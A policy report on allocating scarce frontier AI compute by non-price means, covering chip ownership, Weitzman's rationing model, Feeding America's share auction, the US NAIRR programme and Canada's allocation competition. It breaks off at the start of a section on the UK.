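# Allocating Frontier AI Compute by Means Other Than Price

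## What is being allocated, and how it can be done without price

Compute is the processing capacity that developers need to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and this report uses "GPU" for every kind of AI chip. Frontier compute is compute of the kind and quantity that the most capable current models require. Most of it goes to whoever pays most. Governments also allocate compute by means other than price. They judge applications, reserve shares for their own researchers and companies, hold contests, order suppliers to serve one customer before others, and license exports shipment by shipment. The choice of method matters for AI safety because access to compute limits who can build a dangerous system and who can test one.

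### Who holds the chips, and why they are short

Analysts compare fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip released in 2022 by Nvidia, the dominant maker. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. US export controls use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 therefore has about 15,800 TPP (1,979 × 8). Google's TPUv7 performs roughly 2.3 times as many operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, or about 36,000 TPP. Both measures leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which also limit what a fleet can do.

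Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's stock, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google held about a quarter of the world's stock.

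Owning compute is different from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google's laboratory, DeepMind, gets only part of Google's fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts use at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The estimates have wide ranges, with DeepMind's running from 1 to 2.5 million. Even so, the five together account for well under half of the chips in operation. Much of the rest ranks adverts and posts or serves ordinary cloud customers, so a government that wanted compute for a public purpose would not have to take it from a frontier developer.

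The growth in compute matters as much as the amount. OpenAI's fleet grew about seventeenfold in two years, and the company has committed to spend around $50 billion on compute in 2026. A public cluster of 1,000 H100s would have equalled 1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, but only 0.06% two years later.

Supply has also grown very fast, but it has still fallen behind demand. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier, and $60.1 billion of it came from the largest cloud and internet companies, according to a summary of the company's filing (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Nvidia told investors in August that customers' forecasts implied its sales would double in the following year, but that its suppliers could support growth of only about 70%. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's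 Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Memory chips are the worst bottleneck, and some buyers wait eight to twelve months for delivery.

The H100 is four years old and should be getting cheaper, yet its rent rose 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September, apparently because companies that could not get newer chips rented it instead (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). On 28 November, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and a B300, a much newer Nvidia chip, for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These figures are rough. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53.

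The long delivery times also mean that price alone does not determine who gets chips, even in the private market. BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, observed that private firms often keep to their price lists when demand exceeds supply and ration partly by waiting time. A chip seller with a year of unfilled orders is in that position and has to decide whom to serve first.

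### Chips, hours, access and models

Giving someone compute can mean handing over chips, machine time, remote access or a finished model, and how much control the giver keeps depends on which one it is.

Chips last for years, and their holder can run anything on them, lend them or resell them. An inspector must find them before checking how they are being used. Diversion occurs in its simplest form here, when chips, or access to them, pass to someone the rule was meant to exclude.

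Machine time is a number of GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour) on a computer that somebody else operates. The operator knows which account is running a job and can stop it. Unused hours can't be saved for later. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for the main training run of its V3 model, on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At November's H100 rent, that much time would cost about $8 million. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 supplied the same number of GPU-hours in roughly an hour and forty minutes, though a training run couldn't be completed that quickly.

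Remote access means using chips over a network without possessing them. It overlaps with machine time but poses a separate problem for governments because the chips may be lawfully located in one country while the user is in another. A rule about shipments does not cover that user. The cloud company can cut off a customer if it knows who the customer is.

Recipients of a finished model do not have to train one themselves. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw the service. It loses both abilities if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and recipients then need only enough compute to run the model.

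Official announcements tend to blur all this. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn against treating a national supercomputer, a company's training cluster and a commercial cloud region as equivalent, because a machine's place in a published ranking does not establish that it suits model training or that outsiders may use it. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), by a British research institute, offers a finer classification of programmes that spend public money on access to compute. It sorts them by:

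- aims, such as basic research or support for domestic companies
- eligible users
- hardware, from bare chips to a complete service with software
- provisioning model, from a state-owned machine to vouchers for a private cloud
- usage conditions, which may include safety requirements
- cost, and who bears it

The institute interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and was told that most researchers and start-ups need small clusters of GPUs, with good software and support, more than they need a share of an enormous system. The institute also warns of "value capture", in which the public pays and private companies collect most of the benefit. Open publication was the most common condition it found on the use of public compute, and governments rarely asked for a share of profits.

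### Rules that can replace price

| Rule | How it decides | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Serves applicants in turn | Takes no account of urgency, and rewards those who can afford to wait |
| Lottery | Draws at random among eligible applicants | Gives a pointless project the same chance as a vital one, and invites duplicate entries |
| Merit review | Experts judge written applications against published criteria | Works slowly, and favours established names and skilled applicants |
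| Contest | Ranks entrants by performance and rewards the best | Entrants work to the test, and those who already have compute tend to win |
| Quota | Caps what each country or company may receive in a period | The number goes out of date, and recipients split themselves up to get under it |
| Export licence | Officials grant or refuse each application | Invites delay, lobbying and false statements about the end user |
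| Priority order | The government makes a supplier fill one order before its others | Nobody weighs the loss to the customers it pushes back |
| Subsidised price | The state pays part of the bill | Demand outgrows the budget, so officials need a further rule to choose among applicants |
| Auction in artificial currency | Applicants bid with tokens that buy nothing else | Whoever hands out the tokens has already settled much of the result |

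Real programmes mix these methods. A research ministry may subsidise the price of a GPU-hour and then use merit review to choose who gets the subsidy. Quotas and licences only partly replace price, because sellers still sell to the highest bidder within the limits. A quota also needs some basis for its numbers. BITRE gives examples of governments that set quotas by historical market share, which is convenient but leaves newcomers with nothing.

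### When a ration beats a price

The usual argument for price is that as it rises, buyers with little use for a good drop out and leave it to those who want it more. But a rich buyer with little use for the good can also outbid a poor one who needs it badly. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective…?*, worked out when each effect is stronger.

His model divides a fixed supply among buyers who differ in two ways. One is need, ε, which measures how much more or less of the good a buyer wants than others with the same income. The other is λ, the value of an extra dollar to that buyer, which is high for the poor and low for the rich and averages 1. At a price p each buyer demands

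x = A − Bλp + ε

where A and B are constants. In Weitzman's ideal each buyer gets an average share plus ε, which is what everyone would buy at the market price if all incomes were equal. The loss from any scheme is the average squared distance between what buyers get and that ideal. An equal ration takes no account of need, so its loss is V[ε], the variance of need. A market price responds to need but also to wealth, and its loss is B²p²V[λ], where p is the price that clears the market. Price therefore gets the good to those who need it most more effectively when

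V[ε] > B²p²V[λ]

and an equal ration does so when the inequality runs the other way. Price does well when needs differ a lot and incomes do not; rationing does well when people need similar amounts and have very different means.

Suppose that a rich AI company (λ = 0.5) and a poor safety laboratory (λ = 1.5) both want the same 200,000 GPU-hours. In this invented example, A is 180 and B is 20, counting in thousands of GPU-hours, so the market clears at $4 an hour. In the table, "somewhat more" need means that the ideal moves 20,000 hours from one buyer to the other, and "much more" means that it moves 60,000. In the last row, demand has risen (A is 260) and the price has doubled to $8.

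| Case | Ideal: company / laboratory | Market price | Equal ration | Loss from price | Loss from ration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal need | 100 / 100 | 140 / 60 | 100 / 100 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Laboratory needs somewhat more | 80 / 120 | 120 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Laboratory needs much more | 40 / 160 | 80 / 120 | 100 / 100 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Company needs much more | 160 / 40 | 200 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
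| Laboratory needs much more, price $8 | 40 / 160 | 120 / 80 | 100 / 100 | 6,400 | 3,600 |

When the company and the laboratory have equal needs, the company's greater wealth lets it buy 40,000 hours that should go to the laboratory. If the laboratory's need is great enough, it outbids the company despite having less money, and the market does better than rationing the hours equally. But if the price then doubles, the market's loss quadruples and rationing does better again. Weitzman mentions this effect only in passing, but it matters a lot when a good's rent is rising.

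In the fourth row, the market leaves the laboratory with nothing and still scores better than the ration, because the model defines need as a buyer's own demand with differences in income removed. But the benefit of a safety test goes largely to people who are not bidding. If those people count, neither an equal ration nor a market price will provide the right amount, and somebody has to judge what the test is worth, which is the best argument for merit review despite its faults.

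Weitzman himself offers other cautions. He defends his demand curve as an approximation for buyers whose incomes and needs do not differ greatly. A developer with a $50 billion compute budget and a university group differ far more than that, so here the formula indicates only direction. He also holds supply fixed, but high chip prices do increase supply, though slowly. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had reached $390 billion by November. A government that rations a small public cluster does little to weaken the incentive to expand supply, but one that rationed the whole market at a low price could weaken it a lot. Finally, the model ignores where the buyers' money goes, which Weitzman warns might be the most important consideration. A state that auctioned its GPU-hours could give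 the laboratory the proceeds.

Rations also differ in whether recipients may resell them. Sah (1987), in *Queues, Rations, and Market*, built on Weitzman's comparison, and the working-paper version ranks the alternatives by how well they serve the poor: resellable rations first, then non-resellable rations, then queues, and finally an unregulated market. Resellable rations come first because a poor household that can sell its ration at worst gains some cash. With compute, however, resale means that the person who runs the job may not be the person officials vetted. A tradable allotment of GPU-hours might be better for a poor laboratory, but it would also make diversion easier.

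### Bidding without money

Weitzman compared an equal ration with a price in dollars. Bidding can also work without dollars, and the best-documented case comes from charity. Feeding America, a non-profit, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to 210 regional food banks. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017) describes how it changed its allocation method in 2005. Prendergast, an economist, helped design the new method.

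Until then, food banks waited in a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much food it had already received relative to the number of poor people in its area. When its turn came, it had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and a load it refused still counted as food received. The queue met its goal of distributing food in proportion to need, since an area with 1% more need got about 1% more food. But Feeding America supplied only a quarter of what the food banks handed out and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to an Idaho food bank whose warehouse was already full of them.

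Under the new system each food bank receives a budget of "shares" in proportion to need, which it can use only to buy food in the auction. Twice each weekday the food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and the highest bidder spends the shares it bid. At midnight Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks, again in proportion to need. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly.

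The bids revealed information that no central office had. Food banks would give up 49 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of cereal, because most had more produce than they could use. Prendergast estimates that food banks with poor supplies of their own received 66% more of the cheaper foods and 10% more of the more expensive ones than an equal mix would have given them. Total supply also rose by over 50 million pounds in the first year, partly because food banks began auctioning their own surpluses. There was no control group, and Prendergast infers which food banks were short of food from what they bought, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact percentages.

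An auction like Feeding America's might also work for GPU-hours. Prendergast attributes its success to a steady flow of goods and to participants who stay for years, so that a bidder who loses today can save its shares for tomorrow. A public computing centre has a steady flow of hours and many regular users, but saved tokens are of little use to a laboratory that must test a particular model in the month before its release. Setting the budgets is a harder problem. Feeding America could base them on the number of poor people, but no comparable measure exists for how much compute a cancer project deserves relative to a team that looks for dangerous behaviour in language models. Somebody has to decide that before the auction can begin.

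### How to judge a rule

Efficiency is only part of what is at stake when the good is frontier compute. Three further tests apply to the cases that follow.

Safety oversight is the ability of an outside body to see what compute is used for, test the resulting models and stop dangerous uses. A clause in a grant's terms is weak evidence of oversight. Better evidence would be a log of who ran what, a test result that delayed a release, or an account that officials closed. Prabhakar and colleagues distinguish what a policy provides on paper from what anyone enforces, and point out that a government with substantial public compute can support independent testing directly. A rule harms oversight if it pushes users towards unmonitored chips, or if the agency that should stop a project has staked its reputation on that project.

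Proliferation is the spread of the ability to build or run dangerous AI systems to more actors. For a programme that gives compute away, the first thing to check is the size of the grants. A grant of 10,000 GPU-hours is about a third of one per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V3, so it is too small to produce a rival from scratch, but it may well be enough to adapt a published model for harmful use. For a rule that withholds compute, the evidence is how many chips get past it and how far behind the excluded developers remain. Both are hard to measure. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates of Chinese compute, and a gap between two countries' models can widen or close for reasons unrelated to chips.

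A decision is legitimate if those affected by it have good reason to accept the authority and procedure behind it. Published criteria, reasons for refusals, a working appeal and decision-makers with no stake in the outcome all make a rule more legitimate. Eight of the fifteen people on the committee that designed Feeding America's new system were food-bank directors. They argued for over a year, and one of them, a self-described socialist who had opposed markets, became one of the system's keenest users. Feeding America also set up a committee to hear complaints of unfairness, and no food bank ever brought one. Prendergast takes that as a sign that small food banks did not suffer, which is plausible where everyone affected had a seat or a vote. With frontier compute, a lack of complaints would be weaker evidence that no one was harmed, because many of the people a dangerous model would harm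 never apply for a GPU-hour and so have no refusal to appeal against.

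## The US National AI Research Resource: free compute by application and review

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free computing time, data and access to AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads the programme. NAIRR offers time on machines that federal agencies already support, most of them at universities, along with credits that technology companies donate. It has no large computer of its own. Applicants for either are chosen by merit review.

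### From pilot to operations centre

A federal task force began work on NAIRR in 2020. In October 2023, an executive order by President Biden gave NSF 90 days to launch the pilot, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators across the nation*. The pilot opened in January 2024 with projects that teams were expected to finish within six months (NAIRR Pilot, *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*). That May, the organisers named the first 35 projects and opened a broader call with twelve-month terms. By September 2026, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (2026).

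The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but NSF is now making it permanent. In September 2026 the agency awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award, an average of $7 million a year, will pay for a web portal, training, user support and coordination among the organisations that supply the compute.

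The award does not buy GPUs for researchers. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), excludes from the award buying or running the machines that researchers use, and holding competitions to choose and fund new ones. The centre has a year to propose how it will take over applications from the pilot's teams and two years to complete the change, so the pilot's procedure applies for now.

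NAIRR's political position is also less secure than a five-year award suggests. NSF made continued funding depend on the agency's priorities, the centre's performance and the money available. As of June 2025, NAIRR had neither full authorisation nor a full appropriation (*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government*, 2025).

State and regional programmes may provide more compute. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together to expand access. Some states had already begun on their own. When Nagar and Eaves (2025) wrote *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, New York had launched Empire AI, a computing consortium for its leading universities. CalCompute, a proposed public cluster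 for Californian researchers and start-ups, was then only part of a bill to set up a commission to study the idea.

### One application from form to final report

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) uses anonymised examples to show applicants how to apply. One example comes from a group that wants to train a foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt) many times with different settings.

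The group must first show that its project involves AI and that everyone who uses the resources works through an eligible organisation in the United States. Foreign citizens qualify for all but a few machines. Under the pilot's 2024 rules, start-ups and small businesses could apply if they held a federal grant, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The group also needs another source of money for salaries, because NAIRR does not fund the research itself.

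A team new to such machines can begin with a start-up project. It fills in an online form, gets an answer within two weeks, and may use a capped amount of one resource for up to three months. It can then measure how long its jobs take, which it needs to know for a full application.

The full application is a three-page description. Reviewers consider six things:

- how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas
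- whether the team can start at once and make progress soon
- whether the method is feasible
- whether the team needs what NAIRR offers
- the team's knowledge and experience
- whether the team has justified the amount it requests

The last of these involves the most arithmetic. The group in the example plans 200 training runs, and its published work shows that one run takes about 500 GPU-hours on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, so it needs 100,000 A100-hours. It requests 50,000 GPU-hours at Purdue University and 25,000 hours on Intel's Gaudi chips in San Diego. Together these meet the need if a Gaudi chip does twice as much work per hour as an A100.

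Michael and Middelkoop rate that request as excellent and set it against a poor one. The poor one asks for 18,000 hours on nodes with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, and cites earlier experiments and training runs whose highest figures total only 5,600. They warn applicants that a reviewer is in effect marking a maths problem. (Their own model answers are not perfect. In another "excellent" request, a public data service with about a million monthly users asks for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens, the fragments of text by which the company charges. The stated quantities and prices come to $1,375 a month, but the request has $1,335.)

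At least two peer reviewers read each proposal, in rounds that close on about the 15th of the month. A separate committee then assigns each successful project to a machine or donated credits, and it can reduce the project's allocation or move it elsewhere if a machine is full. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on this committee. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies.

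Successful applicants hear within three months, and setting up their access takes another one to three weeks. They then have up to twelve months to use the award. NAIRR lists each project's lead researcher, abstract and allocation on its website. The team must publish its results openly and file brief progress reports and a final report.

Most academic projects can wait up to three months, but a laboratory that wants to test a new commercial model before or soon after its release cannot, so the two-week start-up route may be its only useful option.

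### Capacity and demand

Published figures for NAIRR's capacity are out of date. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the total in April 2024 at about 5,000 H100-equivalents. But 87.5% of that was Summit, a government supercomputer due to retire that October. The other machines provided only about 625 H100-equivalents. Nagar and Eaves still used the 5,000 figure in August 2025.

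Newer machines have made up part of the loss. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists five systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class GPUs. The largest, Vista in Texas, has 608. The list also includes more than 900 A100s and various older or more experimental chips. NAIRR gets only part of the time on many of these machines because other scientists use them too.

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was almost 1,300 times as large as those 1,360 GPUs. A single training cluster is a fairer comparison. CSET calculated that NAIRR's 2024 machines, at full utilisation, would have needed 64 days to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in 2023. OpenAI took about 95 days. At the same rate, the present H100-class GPUs would need about 235 days (64 × 5,000 ÷ 1,360). The cluster that trained GPT-4 therefore did roughly two and a half times as much useful work per day as these GPUs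 could do at their theoretical best. Training DeepSeek's V3, which was much cheaper to train, would occupy all of them for 85 days, leaving none for other users.

NAIRR is therefore far too small to let academics build rivals to the leading models. It can support a lot of work on smaller models and on models that others have trained.

Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025, which gives some idea of demand. More than half of the requests were approved, but the approval rate doesn't show how much the matching committee cut the requests it approved. Canada publishes figures on such cuts for a similar programme.

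### How Canada divides a shortage

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada runs an annual Resource Allocation Competition for time on the country's national research computers. It measures GPU time in "reference GPU units", so an hour on a fast chip counts as more units than an hour on a slow one. The table is in units for one year.

| GPU time | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 6,164 | 19,475 |
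| Requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Allocated | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of requests met | 21% | 31% |
| Requests left unmet | 18,968 | 30,189 |

Capacity more than tripled in a year, and applicants received a larger share of the compute they requested. But unmet requests also grew by more than half, because demand nearly doubled. Researchers may have been holding back ambitious projects until they had some chance of running them. If so, a government can't tell from last year's applications how much public compute its researchers would use.

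More than 100 academic volunteers, in ten subject committees, score each new project out of five. They consider its scientific excellence and feasibility, whether the resources suit its aim, and how efficiently the team is likely to use them. Staff separately check the technical estimates. The average score in 2025 was 3.9.

The Alliance then converts scores into shares of the machines. For ordinary processors (CPUs), it scales each request according to its score and size. Projects scoring below 2.1 received nothing, and the others received less than they requested, although total capacity exceeded demand. Overall, applicants received 84% of the CPU time they requested.

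For GPUs, the Alliance considers not only the score but also the technical justification and the team's previous GPU use, field and size. Two projects with a score of 3.9 can therefore receive different shares, and the Alliance's results give no single GPU percentage for that score. Across all applicants, the Alliance granted an average of 31 units for every 100 requested.

This approach follows the Alliance's stated principle that all applicants should share the effects of the shortage. In practice, though, a third of the requested time may produce much less than a third of the intended result. A team that wanted to run 100 small experiments can run the best 31, but a team that planned one large training run may have to redesign or abandon it.

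Scaling down requests also rewards exaggeration. A team that needs 100 units and expects to get 31% of its request has a reason to ask for 320. If every team did that, the share would fall to about 10%, and a team that honestly asked for 100 would get 10. The Alliance reports that most applicants request more GPU time than they use, though it attributes this to the difficulty of estimating how much they will need. Its technical review and attention to past use discourage padding. Past use is a poor guide for newcomers, however, and NAIRR's start-up projects handle this better because anyone eligible can apply for one and build a record.

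The competition also left 30% of GPU capacity unallocated in 2025. Any researcher with an account can use this capacity without entering the competition, by submitting jobs that run when there is room. Canada combines merit review for large users with a queue for small ones, and in 2024 it raised the minimum request partly to keep small users out of the review. Many groups in the queue get as much computing time as the competition's minimum award, if they can wait.

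### Donated compute and the Genesis Mission

NAIRR depends on companies more than the Canadian competition does. By April 2025, 266 projects had used resources from federal agencies and 172 had used resources from industry; some used both. Antypas called the partnership very advantageous because it offers a much richer choice than government machines alone. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to their models, which no public supercomputer could replace.

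The donations are useful but small. In 2025 a cloud company pledged a million H100 hours, according to Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). Those hours would cost about $3 million at November's rental prices and are more than a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3, but OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 supplied as much compute in 35 minutes.

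Companies can also stop donating compute. The cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause" in September 2025, and Dahan still listed them as paused four months later. Companies are more likely to stop during a shortage, because they give up more revenue with each free hour. That is also when researchers are least able to buy their own compute.

One criticism of public compute is that it enriches its suppliers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning about this kind of value capture applies to NAIRR. Most of the GPUs in the federally supported machines came from Nvidia, and free credits promote donors' products to students, whatever the donors' motives.

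However, the donated credits cost the taxpayer little beyond administration, and open publication lets people other than the donor use the results. *Now More Than Ever* also describes the alternative to programmes like NAIRR as further concentration of resources in a few companies. These arguments are fairly convincing for NAIRR, where academics bring their own questions and peer reviewers judge them, but less so where companies help to shape the projects.

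The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, gives companies that larger role. President Trump created it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI and supercomputers. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that by July 2026 the department had chosen 278 projects and the White House had cited more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The mission's consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities.

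In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, which together make up 71% of the total. At November's rental price, $2.4 billion would rent about 93,000 H100s for a year. The real quantity of compute must be smaller, because part of the pledge is software and the companies probably value their gifts at their own prices. But even a tenth of those 93,000 would be almost seven times the number of H100-class GPUs on NAIRR's list.

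The Genesis Mission also selects projects differently. Teams seeking its larger grants had to include an industry partner, and companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits among the participants in the first awards. The department chose the overall challenges, which include detecting biological threats early and designing weapons systems faster. This may be a sensible way to solve problems the government has already identified, but it is less promising for a researcher who wants to show that a donor's model is unsafe, since few companies would join that work.

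Bruch quotes the Operations Center's deputy director as saying that NAIRR supports the Genesis Mission by giving more researchers access to compute, data and training. The two programmes can help each other, but they share many donors, and a company that has pledged hundreds of millions of dollars to one may be less willing to give to the other.

### Safety research and dangerous uses

Safety was a stated aim of NAIRR from the start. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a copy of the May 2024 call on a national laboratory's website, lists research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" among its focus areas. The first 35 projects included work on AI safety and deepfake detection, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

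The word "safety" does not appear in the current focus areas. The closest entry combines AI for scientific discovery with improvements in "interpretability, security and trust", where interpretability means understanding how a model produces its output. Most technical safety research could fit under it. Antypas's examples from 2025 include a University of Washington project on removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and a University of Utah study of how robust language models remain after compression. NSF's headline totals do not separate such projects from the rest, so their share of the compute is unclear.

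Safety researchers also need salaries, which NAIRR does not provide. Government Executive reports that the NSF grants cancelled from April 2025 onwards included work on deepfake detection. Free GPU-hours are of little use to a team that has lost the money for its staff. (The United Kingdom has reserved compute specifically for safety work, which a later section describes.)

Screening for dangerous uses is weak. None of the six review criteria covers the harm a project might do. Applicants must mention export-controlled code or private health data, which helps the matching committee find a suitable machine, but reviewers have no instructions to ask whether a model could help someone design a toxin. Each provider sets its own security rules, so some may check more than others.

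NAIRR knows who its users are. They apply through an institution, NAIRR publishes the lead researcher's name, and the operator of a machine can stop a job. These measures are useful for safety oversight, but they do not amount to oversight until someone has the task of looking for dangerous work.

Before the pilot began, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, recommended that NAIRR require more precautions for projects that use more compute (Heim and Anderljung 2022, *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*). A small project would describe its purpose, accept a code of conduct and face occasional spot checks. A large one would go through an extended review, follow federal guidance on managing AI risks and agree to a policy on publication. NAIRR could also require outside audits or red-teaming,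 in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.

They chose compute as the trigger because more compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more good or harm. An applicant's stated purpose is a less reliable trigger because, as they point out, someone could use an AI drug-discovery tool to design biochemical weapons.

Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. Heim and Anderljung suggest a fraction of the compute used in a leading model's final training run. The group with 200 training runs estimates that an H100 is twice as fast as an A100. If so, its project needs the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 hours, or 1.8% of DeepSeek's V3 run. The project would exceed a threshold of 1% but not one of 10%. If NAIRR based the threshold on a model trained with more compute, few academic projects would leave the lowest tier.

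Small projects can also be dangerous, because adapting a published model takes far less compute than training one. Heim and Anderljung partly anticipate this. They would lower the thresholds in fields such as protein folding, where the best models need less compute, and would consider stricter rules for high-risk subjects. For a programme as small as NAIRR, these additions matter more than the main rule.

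Anyone can rent 50,000 H100 hours for about $150,000 without describing the project to a panel of scientists, so a refusal from NAIRR would not stop a wrongdoer with money, and NAIRR's effect on proliferation is probably small. That is a good argument against a long review for every applicant, but the rule on open publication weakens it. A team that accidentally produced a dangerous model with public compute would have to share its results, which could make the model available to people who could never have trained it.

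### Access to trained models

GovAI's other proposal, made by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, was that NAIRR should offer researchers access to trained models as well as raw compute. This would help with publication and with the shortage of compute. They argued that a frontier model takes millions of dollars to train, but studying one can be very cheap. They estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, used at most 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens each and the same amount of output, a total of 400,000 tokens that cost about $24 at the time. For the price of training one large model of 2021, some $9.5 million, NAIRR could have given each of the roughly 19,000 AI doctoral students in the United States $500 for such work.

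They wanted NAIRR to build a platform where researchers could use models through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send inputs to a model on someone else's computer. Researchers could use their NAIRR budgets there even if a company hosted the model. Most researchers would get easy access to most models, but would have to apply to use those with a high potential for misuse. The platform would be monitored for suspicious activity. It could also host models that academics had trained, so that others could study them without receiving the weights.

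The pilot adopted part of this plan. Researchers can apply for credits with OpenAI and Anthropic, as the public data service in the earlier example did. While GPUs are scarce, this is probably the cheapest way to let academics work on frontier systems, because they don't need a machine large enough to run one.

Ordinary credits only let a researcher see what a model does, but much safety research needs to examine what happens inside it. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this problem and argued that a developer could let outsiders analyse a model's inner workings remotely without giving away the weights. NSF also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing system on which scientists can probe and alter the internals of very large models, provided its operators can obtain the weights.

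Another weakness is that the developer controls access. Anderljung and colleagues expected persuading companies to take part to be the hardest step, and suggested compensating them or appealing to their interest in public trust. Donated credits avoid the cost of compensation, but the donor can withdraw them. For research that might embarrass the donor, it would be safer for NAIRR to buy access at the ordinary price under terms that protect the right to publish.

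### Who writes the rules

Researchers who depend on NAIRR have little formal power over it. NSF sets the goals and supervises the Operations Center, and other federal agencies advise on strategy. Suppliers have seats on the committee that matches projects to resources. Users will have a forum that elects its own chair and board and has some independence from the Center. But NSF asks the forum only to share good practice and offer feedback. Feeding America, by contrast, gave food-bank directors a majority on the committee that designed its auction.

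NAIRR's defenders reply that academics do have power over who succeeds, because peer reviewers make the first decision on each application, and that rejected applicants can try again in any month. Users also met in Arlington, Virginia, in March 2026 to assess the resource and raise new needs, according to Internet2's *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting*. Defenders argue further that a public agency can reasonably set priorities because taxpayers pay for the public machines, and that a board of current users might well favour the fields that already receive the most.

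The last reply is the strongest. It would justify refusing users control over individual awards, but not giving suppliers a seat at the matching stage and users none. Suppliers know what their machines can run and how much spare capacity they have, but they could provide that information without helping to make the decision. Canada has a similar imbalance, because the committee that oversees its competition represents the regions and the institutions that host the machines.

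Peer reviewers apply criteria that NSF has already chosen, so they can't add a question about dangerous uses or restore safety to the list of focus areas. The user forum could ask for both, and NSF's review of the Operations Center after 24 months will be an early chance to see whether such requests have any effect.

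## The United Kingdom: public compute and safety research

The United Kingdom has a large public machine built for AI, which NAIRR lacks, and has promised to reserve part of it for safety research. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives British universities, companies and public bodies free time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has guaranteed access, but the plan containing this guarantee does not specify how much.

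### The machines

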